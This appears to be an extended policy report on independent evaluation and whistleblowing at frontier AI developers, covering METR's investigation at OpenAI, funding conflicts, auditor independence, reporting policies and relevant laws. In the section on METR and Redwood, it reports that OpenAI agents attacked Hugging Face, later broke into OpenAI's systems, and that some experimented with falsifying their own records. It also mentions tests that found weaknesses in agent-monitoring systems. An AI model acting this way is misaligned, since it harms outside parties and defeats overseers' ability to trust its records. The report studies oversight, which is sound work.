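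There is no public evidence that Irregular changed a test result to please a client or that Google waited for commercial reasons. Investigating a break-in takes time, and security contractors normally promise confidentiality. But Irregular was the only company that could see that four developers had the same problem, and it had reasons to say little because the fault was partly its own and its clients were paying it. To address this, a contract could require the contractor to report any fault that affects several clients to a public authority immediately, without waiting for each client's permission.

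### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three people from AI safety non-profits, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms in unusual detail. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit they valued at about $400,000.

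OpenAI chose the period the investigators would study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions. One of them, which OpenAI had requested, was whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That was a fair question because some of the tasks were impossible, but the answer could also shift blame from the model to the test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, its plans to fix the problem and the agents' later break-in to its systems. The investigators could therefore describe the agents accurately without assessing the company's conduct.

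OpenAI first planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 records of agents' work, which its staff had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all, and gave them another 1,196 records that overlapped with the first set. On the third visit, they discovered that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. If the investigation had ended after two days, the report would have drawn on about a fifth of the eventual records and would probably have repeated that mistake.

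The investigators were never able to question the main model involved. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn the model from its own researchers. METR had recently argued that outside experts should be able to run the models involved in such incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a broad description of the terms. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. METR kept the right to tell readers if OpenAI had removed something important, and it said OpenAI had removed nothing important apart from the omissions marked in the text. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day as the investigators' 91-page report, according to Fortune's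 *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's account beforehand.

In a footnote, the investigators wrote that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents, and that this had affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They were partly concerned for the public, which benefits if developers keep inviting investigators. They stood by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences are milder because of this concern.

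The published report was still embarrassing for OpenAI. It described about 700 agents taking part in the attack and some experimenting with ways to falsify their own records. OpenAI had also extended the investigation when it could have refused. A commenter in the online discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior, reasoning* nevertheless criticised OpenAI for taking credit for independence while imposing restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The board's investigators do not need an airline's invitation, so they have less reason to worry about being invited back.

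### The allegation about METR's funding

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed "embedded" evaluators with employee-level access. Two days later, the writer Kevin Bass alleged on X that METR had a financial conflict of interest over Anthropic. Bass claimed that Dustin Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help finance two grant-makers, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, that both support METR, and that METR then gives Anthropic favourable reviews. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* summarises his argument without vouching for it.

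Some of this is documented, including the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved to a non-profit. Moskovitz replied that the shares brought him no personal benefit, and Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, replied that they had not gone to his organisation. But Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* reports that most of the money Coefficient Giving has distributed came from the couple. In 2022, when it was called Open Philanthropy, it also recommended about $1.5 million for the research centre where METR began.

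None of this shows that Anthropic shares pay for METR today. METR names many supporters, including The Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute, but neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving. The list is incomplete, so either could still be a funder. It also includes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn, the early Anthropic investor. That is a clearer link between METR and an Anthropic shareholder than the one Bass described, although the list doesn't give the amount.

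Personal ties are easier to prove. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and that its founder, Beth Barnes, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR also promoted the kind of safety framework that Anthropic adopted, so its reputation depends partly on the success of such frameworks. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". At the time, METR was open to donations from some employees of AI companies, within limits, but it now refuses all donations from AI company employees.

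No public evidence shows a donor influencing a review, so the allegation fails on its most serious point. METR has published criticism of developers as well as reassurance. In October 2026 it published a three-week test of OpenAI's systems for monitoring its internal agents, which found several new weaknesses, as an earlier test at Anthropic had, according to METR's *Updates*. METR also questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk was low, according to thezvi. That agreement could mean the risk was low or the reviewers were too trusting, and only later evidence about the models could show which.

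The funding problem may get worse as staff at AI companies give away their new wealth. Semafor expects Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic executives, to handle a large part of it. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers what would happen if that philanthropy became the main source of funds for the organisations that oversee the donors' employer. METR's ban covers donations that employees make or direct, but it might not cover a grant from an independent fund that employees had given to without conditions. METR secured commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, so it can probably afford to refuse such money, but smaller evaluators may not be able to.

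### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on how to make inspectors more honest comes from audits of factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, which averaged about 24,000 rupees, or $480. An honest audit often cost more than that, so some auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

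Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator over two years. Their sample was 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and they selected about half at random for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
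- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the legal limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent exceeded it. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of the auditors' readings wrongly showed a factory within the legal limit.

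Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report a false pass. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so replacing bad auditors with good ones cannot explain the result. The factories responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings normally vary. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

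Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change needs the others to work. Without repeat measurements, for instance, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. If factories could choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring an auditor business. Some false reporting continued under the new system, since auditors still reported suspiciously many readings just below the limit.

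AI evaluations are harder to check than chimney emissions, which a second team can measure again ten days later and compare with the first reading. A second team cannot measure the probability of a catastrophe, but it can repeat the tests behind the estimate, for example by measuring how often a model completes a cyberattack, and see whether the first evaluator tried hard enough. The trial supports independent selection, central payment and repeat tests more strongly than it supports paying AI evaluators for accuracy, because nobody yet knows how to score most of their judgements.

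### Boeing's employees as inspectors

In American aviation, some inspectors work for the company they inspect. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it lacks the staff and often the specialist knowledge to check everything. The FAA used to appoint these employees itself, but under a scheme that Boeing joined in 2009, Boeing selected and managed its own. Boeing paid their salaries under both arrangements.

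Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down. A House of Representatives committee investigated how the aircraft had won approval and reported in 2020 that, in several cases, Boeing employees acting for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had failed to pass on important safety information. Some had raised a concern inside Boeing but had not told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of respondents perceived undue pressure.

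The committee's findings do not show that delegation alone caused the crashes. Boeing had made serious design errors, and FAA managers had sometimes overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favour. Delegation had also worked for decades without a comparable disaster. Still, an inspector whose manager wants the aircraft finished on time has a reason to settle a problem internally. Congress responded in 2020 by giving the FAA a say in who could act on its behalf and forbidding manufacturers to interfere with those people's work.

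### Who picks and pays under the new proposals

Anthropic's arrangement with METR avoids Boeing's biggest weakness. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. METR pays their salaries, and Anthropic cannot veto their findings. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

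Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a non-profit that is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs permission to publish. Anthropic says it may expand those rights after the review, which gives SecureBio a reason to please Anthropic while it should feel free to criticize. Anthropic has also chosen Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has had a partnership with Anthropic since 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude, so it has commercial reasons to keep Anthropic happy whatever Faculty finds.

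Public pressure may already have improved the terms. According to Reuters, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October 2026, weeks after both had promised evaluators editorial independence. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not seek approval over the full text of reports. One proposal was for company employees to watch embedded evaluators at work. That might protect trade secrets, but it would make staff less willing to speak candidly. METR has asked for private interviews.

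Anthropic invited the outside evaluator METR in and can decline to renew its access. Protos reported in September that Anthropic had announced an agreement with METR lasting only eight weeks. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, but the comparison is too generous because a bank cannot choose its regulator or end the inspection.

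Proposals for auditors in law and government policy mostly let developers choose who audits them. The 2025 text of California's AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, let people report auditors' misconduct and stop auditors from silencing their own employees, but it would not assign auditors to companies. Illinois's SB 315 provides for outside audits of frontier developers, so a developer could no longer avoid an audit by hiring nobody. On the usual model of company audits, it would still hire the auditor. The White House accord that several AI companies signed in September 2026 includes independent evaluation, but Reuters notes that it does not explain how this should work. That leaves each signatory free to pick and pay its own auditor.

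| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory |
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund |
| Boeing from 2009 | Boeing | Boeing |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | The developer | The developer, or donors if the evaluator refuses payment, as METR does |
| California's AB 1405 (2025 text) | The audited company, from a register | The audited company |
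| Illinois's SB 315 | The developer, on the usual model | The developer, on the usual model |
| White House accord | The developer, for want of another rule | The developer, for want of another rule |

None of the AI proposals in the table adopts the Gujarat trial's independent selection and central payment of auditors. The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

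A state that wanted to copy the trial could charge developers a levy, keep a list of qualified evaluators and assign one to each major assessment. A levy of 0.2 per cent on Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have raised about $33 million, nearly half of what METR raised in a similar period. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than money. If only three organisations can do the work, they will still have ties to the developers even if the state assigns them at random, and an unqualified evaluator could be worse than one that favours the developer. The state could begin with repeat tests, which need less access and judgement than a full assessment.

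Developers could guarantee an evaluator's access for a fixed period, such as two years, without waiting for a law to require it. They could let an outside body decide whether serious misconduct justified ending access early. The evaluator would still have to think about renewal eventually, but could publish several critical reports before then.

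## Reporting a concern, inside the company and outside it

Outside evaluators depend largely on what a developer shows them, so if managers withhold a bad test result, only the staff may know about it. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which asked AI companies for four commitments:

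- They would not use contracts to forbid criticism about risks, or take away vested pay to punish it.
- They would give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise a concern with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- They would support open criticism and let staff raise concerns in public too, provided that staff protected trade secrets.
- They would not punish people for publishing confidential information about a risk after other channels had failed.

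The signatories accepted that once a company had an adequate anonymous channel, staff should try it before going public. OpenAI had already partly met the request about contracts, having just begun to release former staff from its non-disparagement agreements. The request about confidential information is the most demanding for a company, because it lets an employee decide when secrecy should end. The signatories thought they needed these commitments because ordinary whistleblower laws "focus on illegal activity" (quoted in Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*), and many of the risks that worried them broke no law.

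### A report's path through OpenAI

OpenAI was the first frontier AI developer to publish its policy on raising concerns, in October 2024. In January 2026, it expanded the policy from three pages to 13, and it now handles reports of misconduct differently from concerns about AI safety (OpenAI, 2026).

At OpenAI, misconduct includes breaking the law or intentionally breaking the company's AI safety policies. An employee can report it to a manager, the human resources, legal or compliance teams, or an anonymous service called the Integrity Line. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days and checks that the team assigned to it has no conflict of interest. An investigator collects documents, interviews the people involved and discusses the findings with "the appropriate manager", who helps decide the outcome. The employee who made the report receives an update within 30 days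 unless there are extenuating circumstances. In some cases, such as complaints of retaliation, OpenAI may also check on the employee 30 to 45 days after the case closes.

OpenAI encourages staff to discuss AI safety concerns in ordinary meetings first. An employee who thinks a concern needs more attention can take it to the compliance team, which reviews it with subject experts. The reviewers check whether the right people made the decision with enough information. They may conclude that the right people have already dealt with the concern, or pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is "not considered a formal investigation". It promises to tell the employee when the review ends, but sets no deadline.

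The same event could be misconduct or a safety concern. Suppose a manager leaves a bad test result out of a safety report. If the manager knew this broke a company rule, it is misconduct, and an investigator should interview people. If the manager sincerely thought the test was faulty, it is a safety concern, and the reviewers ask whether the right person made the decision. The employee who reports the omission usually can't know which it is.

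OpenAI has a sensible reason for the separate process, since people can disagree about a model without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and researchers might stop arguing openly if every dispute led to an investigation. But checking that the right people made the decision helps little if those people have a conflict of interest, and OpenAI describes its check for conflicts only in its misconduct procedure.

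The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that helps AI staff raise concerns, had sent OpenAI comments on the earlier policy. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the new version at least partly met 8 of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. AIWI could not tell how independent the compliance team is of executives and the legal department. It found no way to appeal, no direct route to the board's safety committee for an employee who disagrees with an outcome, and no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may have such procedures without publishing them. The review was preliminary and covered the policy's wording, not how OpenAI had handled reports. AIWI also campaigns for stronger protections, which gives it a reason to look hard for gaps.

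Anonymity is another weak point. OpenAI says it cannot use the Integrity Line's technical data to identify anyone, but the content of a report may reveal who made it. If only six people knew about a missing test result, their manager can narrow the source to those six. The most specific reports are the most useful to an investigator, but also the most likely to expose the reporter.

### Anthropic and other developers

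The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, compared eight developers in late 2025 and found that only OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy. Anthropic published one soon afterwards, but AIWI describes it as covering failures to follow the Responsible Scaling Policy, a narrower scope than OpenAI's. Meta's code of conduct mentioned a whistleblower policy, but the institute could not find it. The institute also found no public policy from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

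In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to let staff report violations anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and to send reports about that officer's conduct to members of the board. The exception matters because the officer and the chief executive jointly approve the company's risk assessments, so a complaint about an approval will often concern the officer.

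The institute also asked companies what their policies covered, public or not. The table gives four companies' answers.

| Concern covered by the policy, according to the company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking the law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaking the company's own safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A credible danger that breaks no specific policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
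| Pressure to lower safety standards or suppress concerns | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Misleading outsiders about what a model can do | No | Yes | Yes | No |

These answers have serious limits because the companies described themselves, most of the policies were private, and the Future of Life Institute gave the companies fixed answers to choose from. All four chose the most favourable description of their investigators' independence, claiming that investigators could examine senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI also reported broadly protecting staff who took concerns outside the company. The option it chose covered journalists and civil-society groups, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies. OpenAI reported having no deadlines, but its January 2026 policy has since introduced them for misconduct.

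Data on how companies handle reports would be more informative than their promises. AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six developers and finds that none discloses how many reports it receives, what their outcomes were, or how many of the people who made them later leave. By comparison, a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54 per cent published some statistics on whistleblowing. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymised information each year about the reports that AI staff make under the state's law. This should provide some outside evidence, but it will not cover complaints that stay inside a company.

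Some staff distrust the channels they have. One respondent to an anonymous survey by AIWI expected that using them would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. AIWI does not say how many people answered, and people who reply to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually worried. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that, according to AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, a developer he would not name sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies.

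### Whether reporting works

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, is the largest study of internal reporting. They examined nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed US companies and found that companies whose staff made more reports later faced fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and that the amounts involved were smaller. In a 2018 summary of their early results, a company with one standard deviation more reports than average had about 7 per cent fewer pending lawsuits over three years and paid about 20 per cent less in settlements.

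Companies with more reports did not end up in more trouble, as they should have if reports simply measured wrongdoing. Managers at these companies probably heard about problems early enough to fix them. However, a company whose staff trust it enough to report may also be better run in other ways, and the researchers could not assign trust at random. They also measured costs to the company, and a developer could avoid every lawsuit while still imposing a risk on the public that nobody has the right to sue over.

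In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. In health care, where people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the proceeds, employees revealed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in industries without such rewards.

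Of the employees who exposed a fraud and whose names became public, 82 per cent said their employer had responded by firing them, forcing them out or significantly changing their duties. The sample contains only frauds that somebody discovered, and the same researchers later estimated that about two-thirds never come to light. Some employees who could have exposed those undiscovered frauds may have kept quiet to protect their jobs or, as the study of stock options suggested, their shares.

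It is harder to say whether reporting internally is more dangerous than going to an authority. AIWI warns that it may be, citing research by Stephen Kohn and others in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90 per cent of corporate retaliation cases under federal law. Kohn's law firm represents whistleblowers, so it benefits when they seek legal help early. The figure is also hard to interpret unless we know what share of whistleblowers report internally. Internal whistleblowers would face about half the risk of external ones if they made up 95 per cent of the total, but about three times the risk if they made up 75 per cent.

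Retaliation is also difficult to prove, as a case at OpenAI shows. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. The timing is consistent with either retaliation or coincidence, and outsiders cannot tell which it was. Rules about who has to prove what are therefore important. In California, if an AI safety employee shows that reporting a concern contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

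### The law in force

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Each law defines who may make one, about what, and to whom, and an employee who meets only two of these conditions may have no protection.

*Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for AI staff, explains that California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, gives special protection to employees in the state who are responsible for assessing or managing risk. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The report must concern a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, which broadly means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an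 anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. AIWI notes that OpenAI's policy does not explicitly promise those updates.

Other employees in California rely on an older labour law, which protects reports of legal violations to a government agency, a manager or a colleague who can investigate. SB 53 made this law more useful to them by requiring large developers to comply with their own safety frameworks, so any employee may now report a breach of the framework as a legal violation. SB 53 does little for contractors because, as Transformer notes, it dropped the broader definition of an employee in SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed.

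The European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects far more people, including contractors, former staff, job applicants and those who help someone report. Since August 2026 it has covered violations of the EU's AI Act. A person may report to the employer or an authority, and the employer must prove that any later mistreatment had another cause. The directive also protects someone who goes public if earlier reports did not lead to appropriate action in time, the danger is imminent, or an authority would be likely to fail them. Of the protections in these laws, this one comes closest to the letter's request about publishing confidential information.

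According to Kodama and Chen, these rights belong to staff whose contracts fall under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco can use the European AI Office's online reporting tool but probably cannot rely on the directive if an American employer retaliates. Developers that signed the EU's code of practice, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have promised not to retaliate against anyone who gives authorities well-founded information about systemic risks. The promise covers more people and more subjects than the directive, but the developers made it to the regulator, and an employee could find it hard to enforce in court.

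New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to have no whistleblower provision. New York staff may not need one, because the state's general labour law protects employees, former employees and self-employed contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a manager or a public body, but usually have to raise the concern with their employer before going to a public body.

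No U.S. federal whistleblower law was written specifically for AI staff. In May 2025, the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* with support from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report violations of federal law, security lapses that might let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. Companies could not use contracts to remove these rights. A dismissed employee who won a case would get the job back and double the lost pay.

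Double back pay may not make up for the unvested shares an employee loses when an AI company fires them. Suppose a company fires an engineer who earns $300,000 a year and has $2 million of shares that would have vested within two years. If the engineer wins after two years, double back pay comes to $1.2 million. The bill allows "any other appropriate remedy" but does not mention forfeited shares, so an official or a judge would have to decide whether to restore them.

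The bill had not passed by 5 November 2026. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. In June, he and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but it is unclear what shape their AI legislation will take, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

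### What a stock market listing adds

Anthropic's listing brought its staff under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The Act protects employees of listed companies who tell a manager, a federal agency or Congress about suspected fraud against shareholders. Google's and Meta's staff already had this protection. OpenAI's staff will generally get it once the company completes its listing.

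A later law, the Dodd-Frank Act, offers double back pay and a reward, but only to people who go to the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that an employee who had complained only inside the company was not covered. According to an SEC report cited by AIWI, three-quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. An employee who follows the company's advice to raise a concern internally could therefore lose the stronger protection if the company retaliates before the employee reports to the SEC.

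The reward is 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to over 444 people since 2012. If a report about a withheld test result led to a $20 million penalty, the employee could receive $2 million to $6 million, far more than the $415,000 that the employee with 50,000 Anthropic shares would lose from a 10 per cent fall. The reward could therefore outweigh the financial reason for silence. It also gives the employee a financial interest in finding fraud, and investigators should allow for that.

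Securities law protects investors, so it covers an employee's report only if the employee reasonably believes the company misled investors. A report about a hidden test result might qualify if the company had told shareholders that its models met its safety framework, but a report about a danger the company had openly disclosed would not, however serious the danger was.

### Three people and one missing result

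Suppose a publicly traded AI developer in San Francisco tests a model, and the model completes a cyberattack that could cause $3 billion of damage. A manager leaves the result out of the public safety report, in which the company claims that it followed its framework and found no catastrophic risk. The safety researcher who assessed the model knows about the omission. A product engineer finds the result in a shared folder, and a contractor employed by a testing firm helped run the test.

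| Law | Safety researcher | Product engineer | Contractor | What the report must be about | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Protected | Probably not protected | Not protected | A catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | Attorney general, federal authority, manager, colleague who can investigate |
| California's general labour law | Protected | Protected | Possibly, against the testing firm | A violation of law | Government agency, manager, colleague who can investigate |
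| Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Protected | Protected | Possibly, against the testing firm | Fraud against shareholders | Federal agency, Congress, manager |
| New York's general labour law, if they worked there | Protected | Protected | Protected if self-employed | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger | Manager or public body |
| EU directive, if they worked there | Protected | Protected | Protected | A violation of EU law, including the AI Act | Employer or authority; the public in limited circumstances |
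| Federal AI bill, if it passed | Protected | Protected | Protected | A violation of federal law, a security lapse, or an unaddressed substantial and specific danger | Federal agency, Congress, manager |

The researcher can take the result to California's attorney general and describe either the danger or the false statement. The engineer should describe the false statement, because the general labour law does not protect a warning that is only about danger. Neither is likely to have whistleblower protection for telling a journalist.

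The contractor saw the test but is in the worst position. California law might stop the testing firm from punishing its employee for reporting to the state, but the developer could quietly give its next contract to another firm. OpenAI's policy promises contractors protection from retaliation, and tells them to report to their own employer first unless the concern involves OpenAI staff or is an emergency. This concern involves the developer's staff, so a contractor in this position at OpenAI could go straight to the company.

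A worker's protection depends as much on location as on the job. If the testing firm had sent the contractor to the developer's office in Dublin, the EU directive would apply, and the contractor could report a violation of the AI Act to an Irish authority with full protection. All three might also be protected if they went public after the authorities failed to act.

### Lawful but reckless decisions

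Now suppose the manager hides nothing. The attack could cause $60 million in damage. The researcher reports the result to the chief executive, who decides to launch with safeguards that the safety team considers easy to get around. The framework allows this, and the published report describes the test accurately. Bullock and Arnold use a similar example, but in theirs the company also misrepresents its results.

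California law now protects no one in the example who warns the attorney general, because the company has broken no law and the likely damage falls far below SB 53's threshold of $1 billion. Securities law does not help either, because the company has not misled its investors. In New York, the researcher and the engineer could still qualify for protection by showing a substantial and specific danger. EU staff would have to argue that the launch violated the AI Act. That is plausible because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a duty that broad makes more reckless decisions unlawful.

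When a developer relaxes its safety framework, it also reduces what its staff can report as a violation. An engineer in California who warned the state about a missing safeguard could be protected in January but not for the same warning in March, if the company had removed the safeguard from its framework in between, even though the danger was the same.

A standard based on danger closes much of the gap, but staff would still have to predict how a court will read "substantial and specific". Federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades. In a case brought by a former chief of the US Park Police, the federal appeals court said judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it could happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali and colleagues add that courts have not required a catastrophe. A report of a working cyberattack should pass this test easily. A researcher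 who thinks the model after next may escape human control would struggle to pass it, because the harm is further off and experts disagree about its probability. Bullock and Arnold expect that the federal bill would not protect reports of highly speculative harms.

Even a protected report may achieve nothing if the decision it describes is lawful. An attorney general can sue over a false statement but cannot block a launch because it seems unwise. The report could still show officials where the law is too weak, and Congress could question the company. The federal bill's protection for reports to members of Congress would therefore be particularly useful in these cases.

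### Trade secrets, security and mistakes

Developers have good reasons to control what information leaves the company. OpenAI (2026) says current and former staff may not reveal its trade secrets, except through protected disclosures, because its technology affects US national security. A document showing how a model carried out an attack might help someone repeat it. A rival would pay well for training methods. A dishonest employee could take both kinds of information while claiming to be a whistleblower.

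These risks depend largely on who receives the information. The federal bill would protect people who report to officials, Congress or others inside the company, but not those who give secrets to a competitor or a newspaper. California exempts AI staff's reports from its public records law. Since 2016, federal trade-secret law has given people immunity for confidentially telling a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of the law. This immunity again requires a suspected violation, so staff who report a reckless but lawful decision still risk a trade-secret claim as well as dismissal.

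Sending secrets to the government carries some risk, since agencies get hacked and an official might later join a rival company. A specialist office with secure computers and a few technical staff would reduce the risk better than a general hotline. Employees can also reduce it by leaving sensitive details out of their reports. An engineer could tell an official that a model completed a banned kind of attack and give the date of the test without describing the method. The official could then ask the company for the file.

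Some reports will be wrong. A product engineer who finds one alarming result may not know that the test was faulty, and a dismissed employee may have a grudge. Transformer also describes a fear among executives that companies would become unmanageable if staff could challenge every decision. The laws deal with part of this problem by requiring reports to rest on a reasonable belief. Like OpenAI's policy, they protect people who make honest mistakes but not people who deliberately lie.

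The staff time needed to check reports also looks manageable. Companies that use the hotline provider NAVEX typically receive about 1.5 reports a year for every 100 employees. At Anthropic's size, 5,300 people, that would be about 80 reports, most of them probably about ordinary workplace matters. If each took 40 hours to check, checking them all would take about two full-time employees. A mistaken report could cost the company far more if it delayed a launch, but under these laws the company can still launch while an authority considers the report.

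Employers' case against protecting disclosures is strongest when the disclosure is to the press, because a published secret cannot be withdrawn. But if these disclosures are never protected, an employee has no safe option when the company and the authorities have both ignored a serious danger. The EU's approach is a reasonable compromise, particularly if the employee reveals only what the public needs to understand the risk. A journalist who has worked with many whistleblowers writes in Transformer that almost all of them had already tried an official channel without success.

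## Boards, trusts, recusal and internal audit

If the chief executive will not act on a concern raised inside the company, the next step is to take it to the board, which can dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but had to reinstate him within five days. To stop a capability programme against the wishes of founders and staff, directors or trustees need to learn of a danger in time, have the legal power to act, and have no interests that stopping would harm.

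### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's prospectus describes a share structure that separates ownership from control. The company has five classes of shares, and only Classes A and N entitle their holders to part of the profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them |
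| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | "Certain limited matters" |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |

Each of the seven co-founders has one vote in Founder LLC, the company that holds the Class F share, so any four of them can decide how to cast its 50.1 per cent of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. According to Financial Express, each founder's ordinary shares carry about another 1.6 per cent, which gives the seven about 61 per cent in all. If the founders cannot agree, for example because one has left and the other six split evenly, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as the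 Class A votes, so the ordinary shareholders decide (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

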